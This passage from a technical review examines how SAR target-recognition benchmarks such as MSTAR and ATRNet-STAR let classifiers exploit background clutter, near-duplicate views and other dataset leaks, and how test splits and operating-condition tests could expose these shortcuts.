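| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
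| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter accounted for at least 27% of the decision in every network. In the four largest networks it counted for more than the vehicle, though only slightly more in two of them. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest MSTAR test accuracy and the highest share for clutter, so choosing a network by accuracy would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter.

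The average share for clutter was 32% in the four smaller networks and 40% in the four larger ones. Li and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters can memorise more of the clutter's texture. But the larger networks had also trained on ordinary photographs first, which complicates the comparison. This earlier training probably does not explain ConvNeXt-Tiny's high share, because the network relied on clutter even more without it. Its test accuracy was then 55% instead of 98%.

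In seven of the eight networks, the strongest interaction was between clutter and vehicle, as in the example calculated from Belloni and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues also tracked A-ConvNet during training and found that clutter's share rose early. They infer that the network relied mainly on background differences at first, which makes sense if the background is the easier cue.

One such cue is the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the average pixel value of the vehicle with that of the clutter:

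SCR = 20 log₁₀ (mean of vehicle pixels / mean of clutter pixels)

The ratio differs from class to class, but Li and colleagues found that each class had about the same ratio in the training and test sets. A network could therefore learn to associate a certain contrast between vehicle and ground with a certain label, and this would raise its test score.

A-ConvNet seems to have associated weak contrast with the four classes that had the lowest ratios. For these classes, the vehicle's contribution was negative, so replacing the vehicle with noise tended to raise the score for the correct class. This is consistent with such an association, because replacing the vehicle with faint noise weakens the contrast further.

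To test whether the ratio was a cause, Li and colleagues randomised it. For each chip they drew a new ratio, SCR′, for example from a uniform distribution between 11 and 14 dB, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If a chip had a ratio of 17 dB and the new ratio drawn for it was 12 dB, α would be about 1.78, making the clutter 78% brighter and leaving the vehicle unchanged. After this treatment the ratio no longer indicated the class, and clutter's share of the decision fell, though it remained considerable in the networks with many parameters. Multiplying all the clutter pixels by one number does not change their pattern, so the authors conclude that these networks were also using the texture of the ground.

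The experiment supports their account, but the signal-to-clutter ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the background. A vehicle that reflects weakly has a low ratio on any grass, so a network that used the ratio would be relying partly on the vehicle. Randomising the ratio removes this legitimate clue along with the shortcut. The remaining reliance on texture is harder to justify, because the texture of the grass is unrelated to the vehicle parked on it.

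### What might explain the disagreement

All eight of Li and colleagues' networks used clutter, but Panati and colleagues found a network that apparently did not. Both findings may be correct, because reliance on clutter varies with the network and its training.

The share ranges from 27% to 50% depending on the architecture. The attention modules that shifted ResNet-18's heatmaps onto the vehicle might also affect it, but only an unusual architecture would bring it down to zero.

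Image preparation also affects how much a network relies on clutter. Li and colleagues found that A-ConvNet relied less on clutter after they converted the MSTAR files into ordinary images with the official tool, which increases the contrast and so brightens the vehicles and some points in the clutter. Cropping chips more tightly should have a similar effect.

Augmentation, or randomly altering training images, may also help. Belloni and colleagues trained one network on randomly shifted chips and another on unaltered chips. The network trained on unaltered chips scored about three points lower, and for the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131 it seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle. With augmentation, the areas that mattered were smaller and more sharply confined to parts of the vehicle.

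Earlier training on photographs reduced ConvNeXt-Tiny's reliance on clutter, but earlier training on radar images may increase a network's sensitivity to it. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had first been trained to fill in missing parts of about 180,000 SAR images. It matched ConvNeXt-Small on full MSTAR chips but scored about six points higher, at 79.2%, in the background-only test with the 96-pixel mask. Shaya suggests that filling in radar images teaches a network to model the texture of terrain, but this is untested. Shaya also describes SARATR-X as relying on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but a background-only score cannot show whether this is true on full chips.

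The choice of method may explain more of the disagreement than any difference between the networks. A heatmap shows the influence of each point, whereas Li and colleagues added up the influence of whole regions, and clutter covers a far larger area than the vehicle. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle had 44.5% of the influence and clutter had 35.9%. If a chip contained 25 square metres of vehicle and 600 of clutter, and the influence were spread evenly within each region, each square metre of vehicle would have about 1.8% of the influence and each square metre of clutter about 0.06%. The clutter would be about thirty times fainter on a heatmap, and practically invisible on a colour scale that runs from zero to the brightest point, despite having more than a third of the total influence.

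Real influence is not spread so evenly, and in Heiligers and Huizing's network it must have been concentrated enough for Grad-CAM to show it. But a network can make substantial use of the ground even when its heatmap is bright only on the vehicle. The same is true of LIME and SHAP maps if researchers look at them without adding up the values for each region. Panati and colleagues' heatmaps are therefore good evidence that their network used the vehicle, but much weaker evidence that it ignored the clutter.

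## Near-duplicate images, centred targets and other leaks

Several features of MSTAR besides clutter can raise a classifier's score without making it better at recognising vehicles. Most test chips closely resemble some training chip of the same vehicle, every vehicle is in the centre of its chip, and the image files can contain traces of how people prepared them. Masking the background would not remove these features.

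### Neighbouring views of one vehicle

MSTAR's training set has 299 chips of a single T62, taken from all directions. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring chips are about 1.2 degrees apart. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) similarly describes the MSTAR vehicles as measured at almost every degree of azimuth.

Each chip covers more than 1.2 degrees, because a radar has to view a vehicle over a range of directions to form one image. Take two points 0.3 m apart, side by side as seen from the aircraft. When the aircraft moves round them by a small angle Δθ, in radians, the difference between their distances changes by 0.3 × Δθ metres, and the difference between the round trips by twice as much. The radar can tell the points apart once this change reaches about one wavelength. For a resolution ρ and a wavelength λ, this gives

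Δθ = λ / (2ρ) = 0.03 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.05 radians ≈ 2.9 degrees

At a distance of 5 km, the aircraft covers this angle in 250 m. (A single antenna with the same resolution would have to be twice as long, because the synthetic aperture gains from the changes in both the outward and the return path.)

Two neighbouring chips therefore share about 1.7 of their 2.9 degrees of viewing angle, or almost 60%. A flat plate that reflects strongly in only one direction will appear in two or three chips in a row. Neighbouring chips are much more alike than two images of a vehicle taken on different occasions, although they still differ because some echoes reinforce each other in one chip and cancel in the next.

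### Random splits

Suppose a researcher pools all the chips of a vehicle taken at one depression angle, then randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. Each test chip has two immediate neighbours, each with a 30% chance of also being in the test set. The chance that both are is 0.3², or 9%, so 91% of test chips have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The chance that the two nearest chips on each side are all in the test set is 0.3⁴, so more than 99% of test chips have a training chip within 2.4 degrees. A classifier could score well by finding the most similar training chip and copying its label, even if it had learned nothing that would apply to another T62.

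MathWorks' *SAR Target Classification Using Deep Learning*, a tutorial from the company that makes MATLAB, pools 8,688 MSTAR chips of seven vehicles and the SLICY test object. It randomly assigns 80% to training, 10% to validation (checking the network during training) and 10% to testing. With 80% of the chips in training, the chance that a test chip has no immediate neighbour there is 4%. A small network scored 98.27% after three passes through the data. Its training and validation accuracy matched closely, which the tutorial presents as a sign of a "robust classifier", but near-duplicates would produce the same match even if the network had only memorised its training chips.

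Singh and Singh (2023), in *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images*, compared six networks on eight MSTAR classes by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five folds and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. They mention no step to keep neighbouring views in the same fold. The best network, ConvNeXt, averaged 99.87% accuracy, with so little variation between folds that they called it the most "input resilient". Near-duplicates spread across the folds could also explain the small variation, because each fold would contain much the same views as the others.

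Shaya never re-splits chips at random for this reason, but the standard test of the newer ATRNet-STAR dataset comes with a ready-made random 70/30 split.

No published study seems to have trained the same network on both a random split of MSTAR and a split by azimuth, so it is unclear how many percentage points near-duplicates add to accuracy. *Rollable Latent Space for Azimuth Invariant SAR Target Recognition* (Sagi, Toizumi and Senda, 2018) provides the closest evidence. It trained an ordinary convolutional network on front views of five vehicles, within 45 degrees of head-on, and tested it on rear views of the same five. The network's accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 24.3% for always choosing the most common class.

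This test is much harder than one that only removes near-duplicates. The nearest training and test views are at least 90 degrees apart, the back of a vehicle looks different from the front, and there were only 339 training chips. Sagi and colleagues' own method reached 70.2% on the same test, but part of their network had first trained on all-round views of five other vehicles, where it could learn how a radar image changes as a vehicle turns. The ordinary network's low score therefore reflects a lack of training on rear views as well as the loss of near-duplicates.

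The result is also relevant to the background shortcut. Sagi and colleagues cropped their chips to 64 by 64 pixels to exclude the background, but a square of that size still contains far more ground than vehicle. If the vehicles stayed in the same places throughout, the same patches of grass appeared in both sets, yet the ordinary network gained little from them. Seeing ground from one side may not help a network much to recognise it from the other.

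### The standard test and the same vehicle

The usual MSTAR test trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests on images taken at 15 degrees, instead of using a random split. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition MultiCategory SAR Image Classification* (2024) argues that this requires more generalisation because the two sets were not collected under the same circumstances. It does require more than a random split, but the difference is small.

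*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the azimuth angles are "almost all identical between training and test sets". With a training chip every 1.2 degrees, no test chip of the T62 need be more than 0.6 degrees from the nearest one in azimuth. What remains is the change of two degrees in depression, and its effect on the image is easy to estimate. Lowering the radar from 17 to 15 degrees changes the distance to the top of a 2.2 m tank, relative to the ground beneath it, by

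2.2 × (sin 17° − sin 15°) ≈ 0.07 m

Moving 1.2 degrees round the tank shifts the end of a seven-metre hull by

3.5 × 0.021 ≈ 0.07 m

Both shifts are about a quarter of a resolution cell. By this measure, a test chip differs from its closest training chip about as much as neighbouring training chips differ from each other. The shadow changes more, growing from 7.2 m to 8.2 m.

Most of the test images also show the same physical vehicles as the training images. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) includes this in its definition of the standard condition, under which both sets have the same serial numbers and configurations. A model can then identify a vehicle by a dent, a missing side skirt or an open hatch, which would not help it recognise another vehicle of the same type.

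Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017) separated the two cases in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*. They trained networks on one BMP2, one T72 and the eight types that have a single vehicle, then tested them separately on those vehicles and on two BMP2s and two T72s absent from training. Both test sets contained randomly shifted chips. The last two networks in the table used an added penalty in training. Center loss makes the network give similar outputs for chips of the same class, and contrastive loss also pushes the outputs for different classes apart.

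| Network | Familiar vehicles | Unfamiliar vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial pyramid pooling network | 90.5% | 84.1% |
| Plain convolutional network | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Plain network with center loss | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Plain network with contrastive loss | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar vehicles ranges from 0.6 to 6.4 points, but the two columns are not directly comparable because the first covers ten types and the second only two. Some of the other eight types were difficult. In one version of the network, which recognised only 62% of the 2S1 chips, the unfamiliar vehicles scored slightly higher than the familiar ones. A fair comparison would set the unfamiliar BMP2s and T72s against the familiar ones, but Wang and colleagues give no separate scores for these.

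### Vehicles in the centre of the chip

Centring the vehicles in MSTAR makes the task easier by letting a classifier compare two chips pixel by pixel. It cannot reveal a vehicle's class, because all the classes are centred alike. A real detector may cut out a chip with the vehicle a metre or two off centre, and the same comparison would then match a turret with a patch of grass.

Convolutional networks should cope with such errors better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison, because they apply the same small filters everywhere in the image. If the vehicle shifts within the image, its pattern of filter responses shifts with it. But most networks reduce the resolution in steps, for example by keeping every second value, so a shift of one pixel can change which values are kept. Some also end with a layer that gives each position its own weight, and those weights can become tuned to a turret in the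 middle.

Furukawa (2017), in *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery*, tested how much centring matters with ResNet-18. Trained only on centred chips, the network scored 98.75% on centred test chips but less than 90% when the chips were three pixels off centre in either direction. Three pixels is 0.6 m, less than a tenth of a tank's length. Furukawa then trained the same design on data augmented with random crops, which moved the vehicle by up to two pixels each way. This raised the centred score to 99.56% and the score at three pixels to about 98%. Furukawa concludes that augmenting the training data matters more than network design for coping with shifts.

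Augmentation mostly solves the problem for small errors like these, but it may not be enough for larger ones. Wang and colleagues added ten randomly shifted copies of every chip to both the training and test sets. Their plain network labelled every training chip correctly but only 91.4% of the test chips. With either of two penalties added, the same network labelled 98.2% of the test chips correctly, so the shifted chips contained enough information to reach that accuracy.

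Shifting the whole chip moves the ground with the vehicle, so a model can still use the background as a shortcut. Shaya's masking experiments included random shifts of up to 8 pixels in training, and ConvNeXt still identified most of the vehicles from the ground alone.

If the vehicles in a dataset are not centred and some classes tend to lie in a particular part of the chip, a network can use position as a shortcut. Shaya tested for this in ATRNet-STAR by training a network on only the position of the mask. It scored 5.2%, about twice the 2.5% expected by chance, so position leaks a small amount of information about class.

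### Chip sizes and file conversion

Most papers describe MSTAR chips as 128 by 128 pixels, but the original files vary in size. *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025) gives 54 by 54 and 192 by 192 as other examples. Networks usually need inputs of one size, so MathWorks resized the chips to 128 pixels, and Singh and Singh resized them to 224 pixels.

If the chips of one class share a size that other classes lack, resizing every chip to a common size can let a network recognise the class from the apparent scale or graininess of the image. Shrinking a 192-pixel chip to 128 pixels reduces a seven-metre hull from 35 pixels to 23, while the same hull in a 128-pixel chip stays at 35. Enlarging a 54-pixel chip to 128 pixels makes each grain of speckle more than twice as wide. Cropping every chip to the same central square, as Shaya did at 128 pixels, avoids both effects.

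The strength of the leak in MSTAR depends on how closely chip size follows class. None of these sources lists chip sizes by class, and no study appears to have measured how accurately a classifier could label MSTAR chips from their dimensions alone. The experiment would be easy, since it needs only the width and height of each file.

Work on other kinds of images suggests the risk is real. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) found that in one of the public sets of breast X-rays it examined, resizing removed the differences in dimensions but left a difference in texture, which still separated the classes with a score of about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) isolated the traces of resizing in photographs by shrinking each one, enlarging it again and subtracting the original. Networks given only these residues could tell which collection a photograph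 came from 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than when given the photographs themselves.

Converting MSTAR's raw files into ordinary images can create a similar leak. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to name eleven classes, including SLICY. Nine classes came with ready-made JPEG images, but the BMP2 and BTR70 did not, so the researchers converted those two with the official tool. These two classes caused most of the errors, and the best version of the model confused them with each other. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to recognise the compression, or some other peculiarity of the 1995 collection that both classes came from.

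Either cue would let the model narrow a chip to a few classes but not to a single class. This fits the pattern of errors. The conversion seems the more likely cause, because the BTR60, which came from the same collection and closely resembles the BTR70, had ready-made images and was not among the main sources of error. The leak would also have helped the model overall by ruling out nine classes for every converted image.

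The same study shows how a test set can leak through repeated use. The researchers scored five saved versions of their model on the test chips. The best reached 98.2%, but the average was 95.8%, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that the performance of a version picked this way often fails to carry over to new data. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* lists researchers' advance knowledge of the test images as one of MSTAR's weaknesses. After almost three decades of published scores, some of this selection has probably happened across the field as well as within single papers.

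### Splits that prevent these leaks

Near-duplicates are the easiest leak to prevent, because a researcher can assign whole blocks of azimuth to training or testing. For example, the test set could consist of four 30-degree blocks spread evenly round the vehicle. Chips just outside a block are still near-duplicates of those just inside, so the researcher should also discard the training chips within 3 degrees of each edge. This removes 24 degrees in all, or about 20 of the T62's 299 chips. The same blocks have to apply at every depression angle, or a training chip at 17 degrees could have a near-duplicate at 15 degrees in the test set. Unlike Sagi and colleagues' test, this split leaves training views on both sides of every gap, and no test view is more than 18 degrees from the nearest training view.

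Splitting the images by blocks of azimuth still puts the same vehicle, probably on the same ground, in both the training and test sets. Keeping each physical vehicle entirely in one set would show whether a network had learned the vehicle type, but in MSTAR this is possible only for the BMP2 and the T72.

Taking training and test images from separate sites would give the strongest protection, because the ground, the weather and often the parking arrangements would all change. This requires vehicles of the same type at more than one site. In Ramirez and colleagues' selection, each class comes from just one of the two MSTAR collections, so a split by site would leave each class with only training chips or only test chips.

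## Standard and extended operating conditions as tests

Conditions differ very little between training and testing in the standard MSTAR test, but the MSTAR programme planned from the start to test recognition software under harder conditions as well. Its researchers listed the things that can change a vehicle's radar image so that evaluators could vary them separately. The public data allows some of these extended tests, and many methods score well on them. A good score can rule out a background shortcut only if the ground changes between training and testing, and in most of these tests it stays the same.

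### The idea behind the conditions

Some recognition software identifies a vehicle by comparing its image with stored examples. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, point out that such software can handle only the situations its examples cover. The MSTAR programme set out to build a model-based recogniser instead, which would predict how a vehicle should look in a radar image in a given situation and compare the prediction with the actual image. This recogniser was meant to handle new situations without retraining, so the programme needed tests that went beyond the ordinary ones.

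Keydel and colleagues list a range of depression and azimuth angles, along with changes in squint angle (how far the radar looks ahead of or behind a line at right angles to the flight path), articulation (such as a turned turret), configuration (such as added fuel drums) and differences between vehicles of one type. They also include obscuration, which can be occlusion, where something blocks the beam, or layover, where the echo from a tall object overlaps the echo from the ground in front of it.

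Neural networks learn from examples, as did the software that MSTAR was meant to replace. The same tests measure how well a network trained under one set of conditions performs under another.

Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues set out the logic in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (1995), while planning the programme's evaluations. They divided everything that determines an image into three groups. Class factors are what the system tries to find out, such as the vehicle's type and orientation. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are available to the system. Noise factors, such as detector noise and dents, are unknown, and the system does not try to determine them. A good measurement from the image should respond strongly to class factors, weakly to noise factors and predictably to known factors.

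In these terms the ground under a vehicle is a noise factor, and a background shortcut can arise when the ground varies together with a class factor. Measuring the effect of each factor separately would expose the shortcut if testers varied the ground. But the conditions Keydel and colleagues name do not include the ground, and neither do the noise factors Ross and colleagues give as examples. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, did note that backgrounds vary even more than targets and that ignoring this variation could reduce performance.

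In 2004, Wise and colleagues sorted the conditions in the public MSTAR data into target, sensing and environment. The only condition they listed under "environment" was the change of collection, between Alabama and Florida. They assumed that the collection was "not a significant operating condition" and ignored it when dividing the data into tests. Schumacher and Rosenbach's warning about MSTAR's clutter appeared the same year.

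### What the evaluators claimed

Keydel and colleagues wrote that the extended conditions were designed to reflect real battlefields. They were describing the programme's own tests, which covered more than the public data does. The public target chips vary in depression angle, version, configuration and articulation, but Wise and colleagues' tables list no occluded vehicles.

The programme also had independent evaluators. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999) reviews three years of regular evaluations and treats independence as a critical part of the process. A public test set cannot provide the same independence, because anyone can look at the answers. Wise and colleagues warned users that their test software contained only "unsequestered" data, meaning data that nobody had held back.

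In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) listed accuracy as only one aspect of performance, alongside extensibility, robustness and utility. They wanted evaluators to consider explicitly how the test data relate to the training data. Dudgeon cautioned that running an algorithm over a large dataset may give little insight into how it will perform in situations the data do not represent.

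### The tests on the public data

The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis, 2020) lists five extended tests as the most common. The table adds the standard test and a test on the eight extra T72s in the public release.

| Test | Classes | What changes | Individual vehicles | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | Depression, from 17° to 15° | Same | Same scene |
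| Depression | 3 | Depression, from 17° to 30° or 45° | Same | Same scene, seen more steeply |
| Version | 4 | Individual vehicle, in two classes | New BMP2s and T72s | Same scene, probably a different patch |
| Extra T72s | Varies | Version and often equipment | New T72s | Changes from Alabama to Florida |
| Noise | 10 | Random noise added to the 15° chips | Usually the same | Same, under the noise |
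| Occlusion | 10 | 10% to 50% of the vehicle hidden | Usually the same | Same |
| Resolution | 10 | Resolution, from 0.3 m to as coarse as 0.7 m | Usually the same | Same, but blurred |

The last column uses the collection and scene labels in Wise and colleagues' tables. A scene is larger than a parking spot, so two vehicles in the same scene can stand on different patches of grass. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reproduces a radar image of the Alabama site that shows eighteen vehicles parked in a single array, including three BMP2s and three T72s.

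### Steeper angles

The training set for the depression test contains 896 chips of one 2S1, one BRDM2 and one ZSU23/4. The test set contains chips of the same three vehicles, either 863 at 30 degrees or 909 at 45 degrees. With only three classes, chance accuracy is 33%.

Kechagias-Stamatis gives scores for eighteen methods. The median is 98.7% at 30 degrees and 74.4% at 45 degrees. (The survey's text gives averages of 98.15% and 76.32%, but the scores in its table average 96.4% and 73.2%.) Most of the methods use sparse representation, which rebuilds a test image from a small number of training images. The only purely convolutional network scored 98.6% and 74.5%. Success at the smaller change in angle did not reliably predict success at the larger one. A combination of a convolutional network and sparse representation had the highest score at 30 degrees, 99.6%, but the third lowest at 45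 degrees, 70.9%.

The geometry helps explain the fall in accuracy. Increasing the radar's depression angle from 17 to 30 degrees moves the top of a 2.2 m tank about 0.46 m closer to the radar relative to the ground beneath it, or one and a half resolution cells. At 45 degrees the shift is 0.91 m, or three cells, compared with a quarter of a cell in the standard test. The tank's shadow shrinks from 7.2 m at 17 degrees to 3.8 m at 30 degrees and 2.2 m at 45 degrees.

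The grass also looks different from a steeper angle. Dudgeon notes that a change of a few degrees alters the speckle pattern considerably, so a network could not recognise a patch by its exact speckle. It might still recognise the average texture, and with three vehicles it would have only three patches to tell apart. A score of 98.7% at 30 degrees is therefore compatible with a shortcut. The lower score at 45 degrees is also ambiguous, because the network could be failing to recognise the vehicle, the ground or both. Running the background-only test on the 30- and 45-degree chips would help separate these explanations.

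### Other vehicles of the same type

Worrell, Parker and Bryant report that some types varied so much from one vehicle to the next that recognition became difficult. The usual version test trains on one BMP2, one T72, one BTR60 and one T62, then tests on two new BMP2s and two new T72s. It also tests on the same BTR60 and T62 used in training, which supply 468 of the 1,246 test chips. More than a third of the score therefore comes from vehicles the network has already seen, and reporting the new vehicles separately would be clearer.

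Novak and colleagues tested a classifier on an early set of MSTAR images. It compared each image with 72 templates per vehicle, each an average view from one direction. It had templates for ten vehicles and identified 96% of the images of six others: two BMP2s, two T72s and two American M2s. Equipment affected recognition. The classifier recognised one new T72, which lacked side skirts, in 98% of its images, and another, which had fuel drums on its rear, in 85%. It labelled the rest of the second tank's images "unknown".

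This is similar to the 84% to 97% that Wang and colleagues' neural networks scored on new BMP2s and T72s. These results are some evidence against the narrowest kind of shortcut, memorising the patch of ground under a particular vehicle, because a new vehicle presumably stood on a different patch. They do not rule out a broader cue, such as similar grass, which the patches might share if the organisers parked vehicles of the same type next to each other.

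The eight extra T72s provide a stronger test. The T72 is the only type in both collections, and these eight come from Florida, whereas the three in the usual ten-class set come from Alabama. Five of the eight differ in equipment as well as version or have parts that researchers can move, and one carries reactive armour. The eight vehicles supply 4,577 chips in total at 15 and 17 degrees.

Suppose a network trains on a T72 imaged in Alabama and on vehicles imaged in Florida, such as the T62 and 2S1, and is then tested on T72s imaged in Florida. If it relies on the ground at each site, it should mistake these T72s for one of the Florida types, so a high score would be good evidence that it does not rely on the ground. Some of the training classes need to come from Florida, because otherwise the Florida ground would not favour a wrong answer. The test set also needs other vehicles, because a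 network that answers "T72" whenever it is unsure would score well on T72s alone without recognising anything.

### Noise, occlusion and resolution

Researchers create the other three tests by altering ordinary test chips. This takes little effort and lets them control the amount of disturbance, but the altered chips may not resemble images with real disturbances.

In the noise test, researchers add Gaussian noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 dB, where the signal has ten times the power of the noise, to −10 dB, where the reverse is true. Kechagias-Stamatis found negligible differences between the best methods. Independent noise in every pixel resembles the effect of a weak receiver more than it resembles most battlefield interference. A jammer can produce streaks or false echoes, and Zhou and colleagues list electronic jamming among the disturbances that a robust system should withstand.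 Adding noise to a finished image does not reproduce speckle either.

Noise may nevertheless make the background less useful to a network. In a chip 25.6 m on a side, a vehicle might cover 25 square metres and reflect 15 dB more power per square metre than the clutter. If researchers average the signal over the whole chip, noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB has about twice the power of the clutter but only a fifteenth of the power of the vehicle. A network trained on clean chips that relied on fine clutter texture would probably do badly. A high score on noisy chips is therefore mildly reassuring, unless the network also trained on noisy chips and learned to average the noise away.

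Hiding half of the vehicle removes evidence about the vehicle but leaves the ground intact, which gives an advantage to a network that relies on the ground. In Shaya's background-only test, ConvNeXt identified most of the vehicles even though they were completely hidden. Kechagias-Stamatis reports good scores on the occlusion test for most kinds of method, but such scores are therefore not evidence against a shortcut and could even result from one.

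The simulated obstacle is also too simple. A blacked-out patch removes echoes, but a real wall or tree adds its own, casts a shadow and may produce layover on top of the vehicle. *Foliage penetration study using adapted SAR algorithm for munitions* simulates leaves by distorting the brightness of a growing number of pixels in MSTAR chips. Real foliage weakens the signal in both directions and adds its own echoes, and at X-band it can hide a vehicle almost completely.

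Resolution is easier to simulate faithfully, because a computer can form a coarser image from the recorded radar data. Novak and colleagues did this at three resolutions and built new templates for each. For the six new vehicles, accuracy was 96% at 0.3 m, 92% at 0.5 m and 47% at 1 m. This drop is consistent with Dudgeon's rule of thumb that template matching needs at least 50 to 100 pixels on the target. A 25-square-metre tank hull covers about 280 cells at 0.3 m, 100 at 0.5 m and 25 at 1 m.

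The common MSTAR resolution test goes no coarser than 0.7 m, where the hull still covers about 50 cells. Most methods in the survey scored around 95%, and Kechagias-Stamatis's own network, which received the whole 128-pixel chip, scored 100%. At 0.7 m, the ground around the vehicle covers nearly 1,300 cells. Their average is only 2.3 times less precise than at 0.3 m, so blurring would not remove a difference in the grass's average properties.

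### More than fifty versions

Kechagias-Stamatis counted more than 17 versions of the standard test with ten or three classes, and more than 33 versions of the extended tests. The versions differ in their training vehicles, test vehicles and angles. Chip sizes also range from 64 to 128 pixels on a side.

Methods in the survey averaged 96.5% on the standard test with all the BMP2s and T72s, and 99.1% on the version with one of each. This 2.6-point gap is much larger than the 0.7-point gap between convolutional networks and sparse-representation methods on the easier version. Part of the larger gap may arise because researchers tested different methods on each version, so a reader cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or an easier test. Liu and colleagues make the same complaint about public radar datasets in general.

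*Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud, Schumacher and colleagues, 2008) shows that a common evaluation procedure is possible. It describes how specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organisations evaluated different algorithms with the same methods and data. But NATO restricted the report, so it could not serve as a public standard.

### Why test one condition at a time?

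Suppose a network scores 99% on MSTAR but 60% in a field trial with new vehicles, partly hidden by trees, on new ground and viewed from a steep angle. The trial is realistic, but any of the four changes could have caused the drop. Testing each change separately would show the designer whether to collect images from more angles, of more vehicles or against more backgrounds.

Tests that change one condition at a time also need far less data. Six conditions with three settings each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but changing one condition at a time from a baseline takes only 13 tests. However, such tests miss interactions. A network may perform well with unfamiliar fuel drums or at a steep angle, yet fail when the two are combined. Dudgeon's proposal for a standard series of nested problems, each more complex than the last, would be a compromise, since researchers could see at which step performance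 collapsed.

This is a good argument for controlled tests, but the present ones do not test for background shortcuts. They normally hold the ground constant along with everything else, so a cue from the ground can appear in both the training and test sets. High scores on tests of depression angle, occlusion or resolution therefore cannot show that a network ignores that cue. A controlled test for the shortcut would have to change the ground while keeping the vehicle and viewing angles the same.

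The public MSTAR data comes close to allowing a test in which only the background changes. Wise and colleagues' tables list 743 chips of a BRDM2, a T72 and a ZSU23/4 from a second or third scene in Florida, at depression angles of 30 or 45 degrees. The same three vehicles also have images from the first scene at both angles. A network could train on the first scene and test on the others, with a chance level of about 33%. The vehicles in the new scenes also differ in configuration, such as a turned turret or an open hatch, so a low score could result from either the new background or the changes to the vehicles. A high score would be hard to attribute to the network having learned the first scene's background.

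## ATRNet-STAR and tests on new scenes and angles

The public MSTAR data allows only a makeshift test of the same vehicles on different ground. ATRNet-STAR, which China's National University of Defense Technology released in 2025, includes an official one. Networks train on vehicles parked in the open and are tested on the same types among buildings and trees. Published accuracies on this test are below 35%, although several of the same networks score above 90% when the training and test images come from the same scenes. Removing the background raises accuracy by only about 8 points.

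### Forty vehicle types in five scenes

The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. Liu and colleagues collected the images with a drone that flew 120 to 400 m above the ground and about 350 to 600 m from the vehicles. The drone carried an X-band antenna (3.1 cm wavelength) and a Ku-band antenna (2.1 cm). The resolution is 0.12 to 0.15 m, at least twice as fine as MSTAR's.

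Each antenna recorded four polarisations: HH, HV, VH and VV. The letters show whether the transmitted and received waves oscillate horizontally (H) or vertically (V). MSTAR has only HH data.

| Scene | Vehicle types | Bands | Step between azimuths | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | X | 5° | 41,901 |
| Factory | 40 | X and Ku | 30° | 31,843 |
| Sandstone | 40 | X and Ku | 30° | 15,360 |
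| Bare soil | 11 | X and Ku | 30° | 4,224 |
| Woodland | 11 | X and Ku | 30° | 4,047 |

The drone imaged every scene at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The counts add up to 97,375 images, about half of the 194,324 that Liu and colleagues report. Shaya points out that the larger total includes each image twice, once in slant-range coordinates (distance along the radar's line of sight) and once projected onto the ground.

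ATRNet-STAR addresses two known weaknesses of MSTAR. Its vehicles are off-centre, because Liu and colleagues added a random offset when they cut out the chips, and they appear in several kinds of surroundings. The weather varied much less, since most flights took place between 8 pm and 2 am, in a light wind and without rain.

Within a scene, however, each vehicle stood in few places. Liu and colleagues moved the vehicles in the city and the factory, but they write that time and cost prevented them from doing so often. They mention no moves in the sandstone scene, and the number of images makes any unlikely. Twelve azimuths, four depression angles, two bands and four polarisations make 384 images, and 384 images for each of the 40 vehicle types make exactly the scene's total of 15,360. Each type therefore seems to have one vehicle, imaged once from each direction and probably on a single patch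 of ground. If a random split divides these images between training and testing, a model can use the patch as a shortcut, just as in MSTAR.

### The official splits

Liu and colleagues divide the images in seven ways and report results for ten networks. Chance accuracy is 2.5% with 40 types and 2% with 50.

| Split | Training images | Test images | Change from training to test | Best accuracy | Best network |
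|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | 68,091 | 29,284 | None (random split) | 96.4% | SARATR-X |
| SOC-50 | 18,071 | 17,603 | Little; adds MSTAR's ten types | 85.2% | SARATR-X |
| Scene | 19,584 | 77,791 | Sandstone and bare soil to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | HDANet |
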